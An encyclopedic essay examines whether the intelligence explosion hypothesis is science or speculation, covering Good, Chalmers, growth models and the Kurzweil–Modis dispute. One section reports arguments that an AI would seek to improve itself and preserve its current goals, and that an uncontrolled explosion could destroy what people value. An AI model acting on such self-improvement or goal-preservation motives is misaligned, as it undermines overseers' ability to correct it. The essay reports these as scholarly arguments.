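# Is the Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis Science or Speculation?

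## What the hypothesis says and how its standing came into question

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that once artificial intelligence (AI) can design better AI, the improved AI will design still better AI, and machine ability will grow at an accelerating pace to far beyond human ability. The statistician I. J. Good put the idea into its best-known form in 1965. For the next four decades, futurists, science-fiction writers and internet forums gave it far more attention than universities did. Around 2008, engineers, philosophers and AI researchers began to dispute in print whether it was a scientific hypothesis, and the dispute continues.

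### Good's argument

Good broke German codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, and in 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognize simple visual patterns. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to talks Good gave in 1962. But Good had already written in his 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

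Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) presented the full argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that a machine of this kind would be able to produce better ones than itself. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat points out that people who quote this claim usually omit the condition. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

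In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good passed over. He reasons that if people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, it can design one better than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the new one is better than the first, including at designing machines. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine, and the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. The reasoning leaves open how large each step is and how long it takes, and an explosion depends on both.

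For one of the steps, Good guessed that anyone who could build a machine as clever as a person could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost." He was replying to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who, in a remark that Barrat reproduces, had dismissed the idea of a machine merely as clever as a person, because the usual way of producing human brains is easier.

### Four claims in one

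For the purpose of testing it, the hypothesis is better stated as separate claims:

- AI systems reach human level at designing AI systems.
- The process feeds on itself, because better systems design better systems still. This is recursive self-improvement.
- Improvement accelerates, and keeps accelerating for a sustained period.
- The systems that come out of it far exceed human ability.

A person can accept the early claims and reject the later ones without contradiction. Suppose ability stands at 100 when machines match their human designers. The first generation that machines design adds 10 points, the next adds 5, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Machines design each of these generations, and each is better than the last, but ability never passes 120.

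Or suppose each generation is 10% more able than the one before and takes a year to build. Ability then doubles about every seven years. If this ordinary compound growth lasted, it would leave humans far behind within decades without an explosion. So someone can also expect machines far more able than humans while denying that the growth rate will rise. An explosion requires the percentage gain per generation to grow, or the time between generations to shrink, over many doublings.

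Proof that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors would support the claim that feedback exists, but it would not show whether the feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate, or for how long.

All of these claims, like the points and percentages above, also depend on the assumption that intelligence can be measured on a common scale. Chalmers adopts it to simplify and admits that someone might deny it.

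### The looser word "singularity"

Much of the confusion comes from a second term, "the singularity", which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized as a name for a break in human history. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways to reach it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the computers resemble Good's machine. Vinge agreed with Good about the runaway, but also stressed that people could not predict what would come after it. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded" and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

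In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a Springer volume of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues write that the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the outcome of a general acceleration of technology, which he expects to transform human life around 2045. They also distinguish two scenarios that share the name: in one, software minds surpass people, and in the other, people enhance themselves into something posthuman.

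Anders Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One is the inflection point of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what Good had in mind. Sandberg also blames the word for leading readers to assume a literal mathematical infinity and lazily dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

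An intelligence explosion is one version of a singularity, and one version could be true even if another is false. AI systems could keep finding better software for themselves after computer hardware stopped improving. Hardware could also keep improving for decades without any machine designing its successor. Showing that Kurzweil's curves are right or wrong therefore does not settle whether Good was right.

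### Three growth curves

Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing three kinds of growth. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, as with money at a fixed interest rate. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

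The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. The logistic quantity has a ceiling of 20. Each doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes four-fifths as long as the one before.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 6.6 | 8 | 17 |
| 40 | 10.2 | 16 | 148 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 32 | infinite |
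| 100 | 19.8 | 1,024 | no value |

At year 20, the three curves are at 3.8, 4 and 4.9. Technological progress is hard to measure, and with an error of 25% either way, no one could tell which curve it was following. By year 40, the curves differ by a factor of more than ten.

Sandberg discusses an equation that covers both curves without a ceiling: dX/dt = gX^φ. X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant, and the exponent φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the search for more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity in finite time (the hyperbolic column has a φ of about 1.3). If φ is less than 1, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The logistic curve needs an extra term for the ceiling K: dX/dt = r(K − X)X, so growth slows toward zero as X approaches K.

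A small change in assumptions can move a model from one kind of growth to another. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* gives an example in which computers produce knowledge and knowledge improves computers. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and the solution goes to infinity at a finite time. Vinge himself wrote of "an exponential runaway", which is a common mistake, because exponential growth takes the same time for each doubling and so never reaches infinity at a finite time.

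The simplest account of hyperbolic growth in AI is what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. In this scenario, processor speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. That is physically impossible, as Chalmers grants, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits. Growth could be hyperbolic for a while and still level off far above human level. An advocate and a critic may therefore both expect an S-curve in the end and disagree only about its height and its steepest part.

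Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, read a hyperbola as a warning that the trend cannot last, since nothing real becomes infinite, and that a different regime must replace it before the critical date. Their example is human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was mostly a joke, but the curve kept fitting new data for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, population departed from the curve around 2000, which Nagy and colleagues attribute mostly to falling fertility. The earlier fit had given no indication of when the curve would fail.

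### From magazine issue to academic volume

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. Its opening article, *Waiting for the Rapture*, complained that the debate was "too rarely a real argument". The magazine invited neuroscientists, a roboticist, an economist, a philosopher and others, most of whom had taken no public position for or against the singularity, and gave Vinge the last word. The science writer John Horgan, who was harsher than most, concluded that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision", a conclusion the blog The Dish reprinted in *The Singularity* (2008).

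The opening article offered little argument at the crucial point. Its author asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's belief that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." The author mainly criticized the hope of escaping death by uploading one's mind to a computer. Good's argument does not depend on that hope, and the author acknowledged that some versions of the singularity leave it out. The author also accepted that computers would become "stupendously powerful" and treated re-creating the brain's functions in a machine as a matter of time.

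Chalmers spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and published his paper the following year. He thought academics had neglected the subject, perhaps because of its "highly speculative flavor", so he set out the case as numbered premises to make opponents say which one they denied. The paper became the subject of a symposium that filled two issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The guest editor, Uziel Awret, recounts in his *Introduction* (2012) that the symposium grew out of a conversation at a party after a 2010 conference in Tucson.

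Chalmers's reply to the commentators, also titled *The Singularity* (2012), contains a rough count of the 26 articles by position. About four agreed that a singularity is likely, and about eleven leaned that way or discussed the idea sympathetically. Three were mildly skeptical and about seven were wholehearted skeptics. The count is weak evidence of expert opinion, because the journal gathered the articles by invitation and submission and Chalmers, a party to the dispute, sorted them himself. His judgment that only three of the seven wholehearted skeptics engaged his arguments in detail is more informative.

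The Springer volume, published in April 2013 with a 2012 copyright, was the most deliberate attempt to get the two sides to answer each other. Seventeen of its twenty chapters have at least one published reply, often from an opponent. For example, Vinge and Kurzweil both respond to the physicist Theodore Modis's chapter on why the singularity cannot happen. In the opening chapter, Eden and colleagues report that critics dismiss the forecasts as speculative, empirically unsound or even pseudo-scientific. They write that someone must restate any version of the hypothesis as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture" before scientists can adopt it. A conjecture is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it to be wrong.

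To that end they put fifteen questions to contributors. The most searching was about the hypothesis's empirical content: "Can it be refuted or corroborated, and if so, how?" Good's argument does badly on this question because it is a conditional, and no observation could refute it until somebody builds a machine that can design better machines. Contributors were also asked what exactly is accelerating and which metrics show it, which is a harder question for Kurzweil than for Good. They were asked for the necessary and sufficient conditions of an explosion, and how likely one actually is. Other questions were whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, has the same standing as the laws of thermodynamics, and whether evidence of rising machine intelligence can be "extrapolated reliably".

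Advocates had not entirely ignored such demands. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. That sign is observable, but it concerns the preconditions of an intelligence explosion more than the explosion itself. The editors applied a much looser test to the essays than to the hypothesis. They counted any manuscript that combined acceleration with a discontinuity as being about the singularity, so the volume includes chapters on brain emulation and human enhancement as well as AI.

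The topic nevertheless gained respectability. In March 2013, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter welcomed it as finally "scientifically acceptable" in a review on the publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue over how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* turned to how people might survive one.

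### Whether it is true, and whether the forecasts are rigorous

Critics in this literature often conflate whether an intelligence explosion would occur with whether the people who forecast it have reasoned carefully enough to be relied on. Horgan's remark about religion concerns the forecasters' reasoning, as does most of the scorn in *IEEE Spectrum*. If those critics are right, readers should give the forecasts little weight, but the hypothesis might still be true, because people can believe a true thing for bad reasons.

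Advocates can make the opposite mistake of treating a carefully constructed argument as a well-founded forecast. Chalmers was careful not to. When he estimated how many centuries it might take to simulate a brain and its surroundings, he conceded that his figures "are not science" but maintained that they were reasonable.

Good's paper contains both a hypothesis and a forecast. In a sentence that Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so the forecast failed. The hypothesis remained untested because the machine whose effects Good had described did not yet exist.

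## The argument that machines able to design machines would set off an explosion

Nobody had built the machine that Good described, so advocates could only argue from how it would work. Chalmers made the most careful version of this argument in 2010, and two chapters of the Springer volume build on it. One lists what digital minds could do that brains cannot, and the other responds to a list of possible bottlenecks.

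### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
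- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war or a decision to stop. The time limits are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Other advocates expected human-level AI within a few decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it in the next three, although he gave better than even odds that it would arrive before 2100.

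Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, meaning to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The evolutionary argument fared worse in the symposium. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that anyone who asks how likely it was to evolve will belong to a species that had that luck. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation to support the premise and gave evolution a secondary role.

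That choice makes the step to AI+ harder, because making a brain emulation more exact does not make it more intelligent. The step requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent AI. He says biological reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since people have improved almost every program ever written. He expects that emulation, if it came first, would help researchers find an extendible method, for example by letting emulated scientists work on faster hardware.

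The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), objects to Chalmers's machine learning example. He says Chalmers confuses the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at it. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to write a chess program. This objection does little to weaken the step from AI to AI+, because human engineers could make the improvements. It matters much more for the step from AI+ to AI++, which the machines have to take themselves.

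### The size of the steps

For that last step, Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. If every machine in the series can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, then the series continues by mathematical induction and reaches AI++ after enough steps.

Chalmers reports an objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that the sum of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to 2, however many there are. Walsh makes the same point about a system that improves itself infinitely many times. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition under which each step is at least δ, so the steps cannot shrink toward zero.

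The reply is logically correct, but a definition cannot guarantee that machines will keep taking steps of the required size. That requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked it, arguing that research problems get harder.

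Shrinking gains do not by themselves refute Chalmers's argument either, because their sum can still grow without limit. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does so, although it needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Even if the sum has a limit, that limit may be high. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%. The table starts from the same 10% and varies how fast the gains shrink.

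| Each percentage gain, relative to the one before | Highest level (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% as large | 1.21 |
| 90% as large | 2.65 |
| 98% as large | about 130 |
| Equally large | no ceiling; passes 100 in the 49th generation |

Chalmers suggests a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. Machines would reach it if each gain in intelligence were a fiftieth smaller than the last, but would fall far short if each were a tenth smaller. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink, and he has no estimate of that rate.

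He offers only an intuition and an example. He expects that a 10% increase in ability would lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. Even among people, he says, small differences in ability produce large differences in what they design. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing also had the mathematics of earlier generations to build on, and other people of similar ability have designed nothing comparable, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from the difference in intelligence.

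A teacher in an audience at Berkeley noted that what holds for designing machines may also hold for teaching people, and Chalmers developed the idea into a parody of Good's argument. It defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and pupils' brains have a limited capacity. Since the parody has the same form as the original, if Good was right about machines, it must be because of some fact about machine design, and that fact needs its own evidence. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for an explosion might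 depend largely on it.

### Doing without a scale of intelligence

Whether the steps shrink also depends on the measuring scale. Suppose four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some test. The formula 1 − 1/score converts those scores to 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, so the same machines now improve by smaller and smaller steps and approach a ceiling of 1. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He asks only that the measure fit people's intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions are little help with systems far outside human experience.

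His better answer does not rely on intelligence. Let G be some specific ability, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying if people can create a system with more of it than they have, and if multiplying G by some factor always multiplies G′ by at least as much. Suppose people build a system with 1.1 times their own G. Its G′ is at least 1.1 times theirs, so it can build a system with at least 1.1 times its own G, and the same holds for that system. After 49 generations, G is more than a hundred times the human level. If abilities that people care about more, such as doing science, also rise when G gets high enough, they explode too.

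This version can be tested, because researchers can measure how well a system programs and check whether better programming systems produce even better ones. It has to hold only for one kind of system over enough generations.

Even if the argument succeeds, it proves less than its name suggests, because constant 10% gains make growth accelerate only if the generations keep getting shorter. Chalmers notes that his induction leaves out the words "soon after", and he restores them by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains do. But a single switch to fast hardware shortens the generations only once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that modelers have neglected the generation time, which is the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. He shows that capability cannot become infinite at a finite date unless this time rapidly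 approaches zero.

### Attempts to prove it impossible

Some critics have tried to rule out the process mathematically. According to Chalmers, Selmer Bringsjord argued that a machine with the power of an ordinary computer can never create one that computes things no ordinary computer can, and that AI++ is therefore out of reach. Chalmers answers that if human minds are within the power of ordinary computers, then so are those of mice, apes and Einstein. That class plainly includes a wide range of intelligence, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that humans are near the top of it.

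McDermott also offered a proof, which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe in *Intelligence Explosion*. He defined a method as extendible if its successive programs quickly solve ever larger cases of NP-complete problems, which are notoriously hard. If P ≠ NP, meaning that no fast general solution to these problems exists, then no method is extendible. Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that P ≠ NP is probably true but deny that it matters, because an explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who cannot solve these problems quickly either. They add that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed a faulty draft of McDermott's article because of a miscommunication, so the printed exchange may not show his case at its best.

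A later attempt, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), ranks machines by the computable ordinals they know. Ordinals are numbers that continue the count beyond infinity. A machine that designs another would presumably know the new machine's code and know that its mathematical claims are true. The designer would then know all the mathematics that the new machine knows and more, so the new machine must rank lower. A descending sequence of ordinals always ends, so the chain of machines would end too. The paper allows one exception, for machines that design together.

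The assumption about what designers know is the weak point. People who train a neural network know its code, but they do not know that all its statements are true, and the network can turn out to be better at mathematics than they are. The standard used in all three proofs is also far from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

### What the defeaters exclude

Chalmers thinks that if an explosion does not happen, the most likely reason is that people or machines do not want it. People might ban the work, or AI+ systems might decline to build successors, perhaps because they are intelligent enough to see that these would not serve their interests. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not impose one, because it would only raise the chances of a foreign power developing the technology first.

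He avoids defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, since that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. But he does count shortages of resources such as energy and money, though he admits that a shortage could also be classed as a lack of ability. Counting shortages as defeaters weakens the argument as a prediction, because most feedback loops in nature stop, as he says, when they run out of something. If self-improving AI stalled for lack of electricity, a defender could say that a defeater had intervened and that the argument still stood.

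### What digital minds could do that brains cannot

Muehlhauser and Salamon, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. If it comes, they see a good chance that an intelligence explosion will produce vastly superhuman AI. They argue that this explosion could destroy everything people value unless it is controlled, in which case it would benefit people enormously.

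They are more careful about dates than most earlier forecasters. They point out that experts often predict little better than laypeople, and that hardware trends do not show when anyone will write the software. One of their models treats the arrival of AI as a yearly toss of a coin with unknown bias. By 2012, 56 years had passed without success since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth. If the chance of success were 10% a year, the probability of 56 straight failures would be 0.3%. If it were 1% a year, that many failures would be unsurprising. This record is therefore evidence against imminent AI, but it is little help in distinguishing an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

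They then list what might slow progress or speed it up. Moore's law might end, the easy discoveries might run out, society might collapse, or people might decide against AI. Progress could speed up because of cheaper hardware, neuroscience, a growing number of scientists, and the prospect of profit and power for whoever gets there first. They also cite better algorithms. Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, and six years later Deep Junior needed only a hundredth of that. They credit the greatest leaps in speech recognition and translation to massive datasets more than to faster hardware or better algorithms.

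These are real data, but no formula turns them into a probability. Muehlhauser and Salamon said only that 90% confidence in either direction would be a mistake, and they conceded, "This claim is not scientific". Their guess about the route was partly right. They gave special weight to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner that no computer can run exactly, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help. The large language models of the 2020s owe far more to the massive datasets.

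The argument that machines could go well beyond human ability starts with the brain's physical limits. The brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons, and the skull and the body's energy supply leave little room for more, whereas a machine could fill a warehouse. Nerve fibers carry signals at 75 meters per second or less, and neurons fire so slowly that the brain cannot rapidly perform any computation of more than about 100 consecutive steps. The owner of a trained software system can also copy it onto every available computer and edit it far more precisely than a surgeon can operate on a brain. Copies that share a goal would avoid many of the conflicts that hamper human teams.

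The chapter uses analogies to judge how much intelligence these advantages would add. Human brains are about 3.5 times the size of chimpanzees', and among people brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.35, which accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation. Neither figure shows what would happen to a mind a thousand times larger. To illustrate copying, the chapter cites the pharmacy chain CVS, which can install an improved ordering system in more than 4,000 stores at once. This shows how an improvement can spread, but it doesn't involve a system designing its own replacement.

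The case for the explosion itself rests on argument alone. Muehlhauser and Salamon reason that an AI with almost any goal would find more intelligence useful in pursuing it, so an AI better than people at designing AI would have a motive to improve itself. This partly answers Chalmers's worry about unwilling machines. But they also argue that an AI would want to preserve its present goals, and such an AI has a reason to be wary of building a successor whose goals might differ. They refer the reader to Chalmers on whether the improvements would add up to an explosion, and his support for that step is the comparison between Turing and an average person.

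They argue that the feedback would become strong only as automation nears completion, because when AI does part of the design work at superhuman speed, the work left to people becomes the bottleneck. If the automated part takes no time, going from 50% to 51% automation raises the overall speed from 2 times to 2.04 times the original, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 times to 100 times. On this reasoning, modest effects at the start are a poor guide to what would happen once the last human tasks were automated.

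### Bottlenecks

In January 2011, Sandberg asked an email list what would limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and lightspeed delays in signals. Loosemore and Goertzel (2012) answer him item by item in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They assume that a human-level AI that understands its own design already exists, and ask whether it could lead to systems 100 or 1,000 times as capable.

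Money is the easiest constraint to overcome. They argue that once a working prototype existed, governments would fund it as the United States funded the Apollo program, for fear that a rival would finish first. Hardware would be a constraint at the start. If the first system needed a world-class supercomputer, industry could build perhaps hundreds in a couple of years but not a million, so few copies of the system could work on the next design. They expect this to delay the explosion but not prevent it, since the copies would help make hardware cheaper.

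Experiments are a harder problem, because some take a fixed time no matter who runs them. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that research today is short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if research had also just reached the limits of experimental speed. They add that companies complain about the cost of research staff, never about how slow nature is. Drug companies might be an exception, since they wait years for clinical trials. Research can also be short of both scientists and experimental speed without any coincidence. A laboratory on a fixed budget hires scientists until the next one would add less than the same money spent on equipment, so both usually limit its work at the same time. If thought became a thousand times faster and experiments did not, scientists would spend most of their time waiting. Loosemore and Goertzel allow for this in their conclusion,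 where the promise of a thousand years of science in one year assumes that the speed of experiments does not become a significant factor.

They argue that software complexity need not prevent an explosion, because an AI unable to improve its own program could design faster hardware instead. They argue similarly about bandwidth and the speed of light. Neurons signal only about once a millisecond, so electronics could speed up a brain-like system a thousandfold before such limits applied. That helps only if the first human-level AI runs at the speed of neurons. If it already needs the fastest available chips to keep up with a person, it will have used much of the speed advantage of electronics over neurons before the explosion begins.

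Extra speed also may not amount to greater intelligence. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as the power to achieve goals divided by the resources used, so on their definition extra hardware adds power but no intelligence. Great speed would still change the world. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. But that project also had to build enormous plants to make uranium and plutonium, which quicker thinking alone would not have done.

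The futurist Peter Bishop, in a comment that follows the chapter, argues that a human-level AI would not have to understand its own design. People do not understand theirs, and they might build such an AI without understanding how it works, especially if it were a neural network. This is a fair criticism of what Loosemore and Goertzel call the one absolute prerequisite for an explosion, but it does not rule one out, because engineers regularly improve neural networks by trial and error without being able to explain the networks' judgments.

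Bishop's stronger objection is about speed. He points out that the only presumed case of one intelligence creating another is people creating AI, which would have taken some 50,000 years. He accepts that intelligent machines would probably lead to further ones, but of explosive development he writes, "Who knows?" Loosemore and Goertzel say the first human-level AI might double its intelligence in two months or in five years, depending largely on its hardware. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and 50 years at the slower one. They would call either an explosion, and even an increase that took a century, so their definition covers steady growth without acceleration.

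## The argument from accelerating trends, and the S-curve reply

Ray Kurzweil argues mainly from historical trends, whereas Chalmers and his allies argued from how machines would build machines. Kurzweil collects measurements of technology that go back a century or more, finds that they rise by a steady or growing percentage each year, and extends them to the middle of this century. His argument needs only the trend to continue, so it can stand even if each machine improves less on the one before. Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster of growth, replied that such trends always level off.

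### A trend that outlives its technologies

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people misunderstand the future because, like their forebears, they expect it to resemble the present. His law is that the capacity and price-performance of information technologies grow exponentially. The best-documented case is the number of calculations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Kurzweil says in his reply to Modis in the Springer volume that this number has been rising for well over a century, and that the rise is speeding up.

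No single technology lasted that long. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then turned to transistors and later to integrated circuits. Kurzweil counts five such methods of computing, which he calls paradigms, and expects chips built in three dimensions to be the sixth. Each paradigm grows slowly, then fast, then levels off. By then engineers have started on the next one, and the combined trend stays exponential.

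The law is therefore much harder to dismiss than a forecast about one technology. Kurzweil agrees with the common criticism that transistors cannot shrink forever, and in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted that Moore's law would end before 2020. He also accepts that the matter and energy required for computing set an ultimate limit. He calculates that this limit leaves room for computing to improve by a further factor of trillions, about as much as it has improved already.

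But a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only under certain conditions. Suppose each paradigm improves computing a hundredfold before it levels off, and the next is always ready at that moment. If inventors instead take longer to find each successor, or if later paradigms offer only a tenfold gain, the overall trend slows. Kurzweil's evidence that successors arrive on time is that they have done so at least four times, which is a real regularity but a small sample. The physical limit leaves room for more paradigms, but people still have to invent them.

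In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil explains why steady growth can feel like an explosion. He recalls that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled three times from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took it from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the consequences were far larger.

He also argues that the law is not limited to hardware. One of his examples comes from the optimization expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a gain of some 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The example partly answers Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's criticism of him, that software lags behind hardware, but it is a single problem in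 a field where progress was unusually fast.

Even a perfectly reliable law would show only that cheap hardware will arrive on a predictable schedule, which would not establish Good's hypothesis. Kurzweil himself calls speed and memory necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

### How Modis gets a ceiling

Every exponential that describes real growth is part of some S-curve, according to Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*. His chapter in the Springer volume, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), which also accuses Kurzweil of pseudo-science, tries to work out how much growth remains. It starts from the logistic formula:

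X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which growth is halfway there, and a sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = M·e^(a(t − t₀)). Let p be the share of the ceiling reached so far, X/M. Then E/M equals p/(1 − p), and dividing E by X shows that the exponential is 1/(1 − p) times as high as the S-curve. The excess, as a fraction of the S-curve's current level, is therefore 1/(1 − p) − 1, which is again p/(1 − p). (Modis describes it as a fraction of the ceiling, but his numbers are fractions of the current level.)

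| Share of the ceiling reached | Excess of the exponential over the S-curve | Ceiling, relative to the current level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2 times |
| 25% | 33% | 4 times |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 times |
| 1% | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 times |

Modis expects most readers to agree that nobody could still confuse an exponential with an S-curve once the exponential is 15% higher. The gap reaches 15% when the S-curve is at 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is about 7 times today's level.

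The table gives the height of the ceiling if growth has reached 13% of it. Using the word "today's" assumes that growth has reached that point, which the algebra doesn't show. If measurements still agree with an exponential to within 15%, growth has reached at most 13% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is at least 7.7 times the current level. It could also be a thousand or a trillion times the current level, because the gap between the exponential and the S-curve would then be too small to measure. In general, if the data match an exponential to within a fraction e, the ceiling is at least 1 + 1/e times the current level, but the data set no upper limit on it.

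Modis gets his maximum from a different claim, that a process which has completed less than about 10% of its growth cannot seriously affect society. He compares such a process to a tree seedling, which rabbits can still eat. He places the "knee", the point at which growth begins to have explosive effects, at 7% to 13% of the ceiling for US oil production, the number of transistors on a microprocessor, and world population. He concludes that a technology at its knee can grow by a factor of 14 at most.

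However, a technology's effects depend on what it can do, not on how close it is to an unknown future maximum. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, while Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip of 2023, has 92 billion. The 486 therefore had less than a seventy-thousandth of the eventual maximum, whatever that turns out to be, yet personal computers had already changed office work by 1989. Where Modis places the knee is also a matter of judgment, as he admits. He correctly notes that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes.

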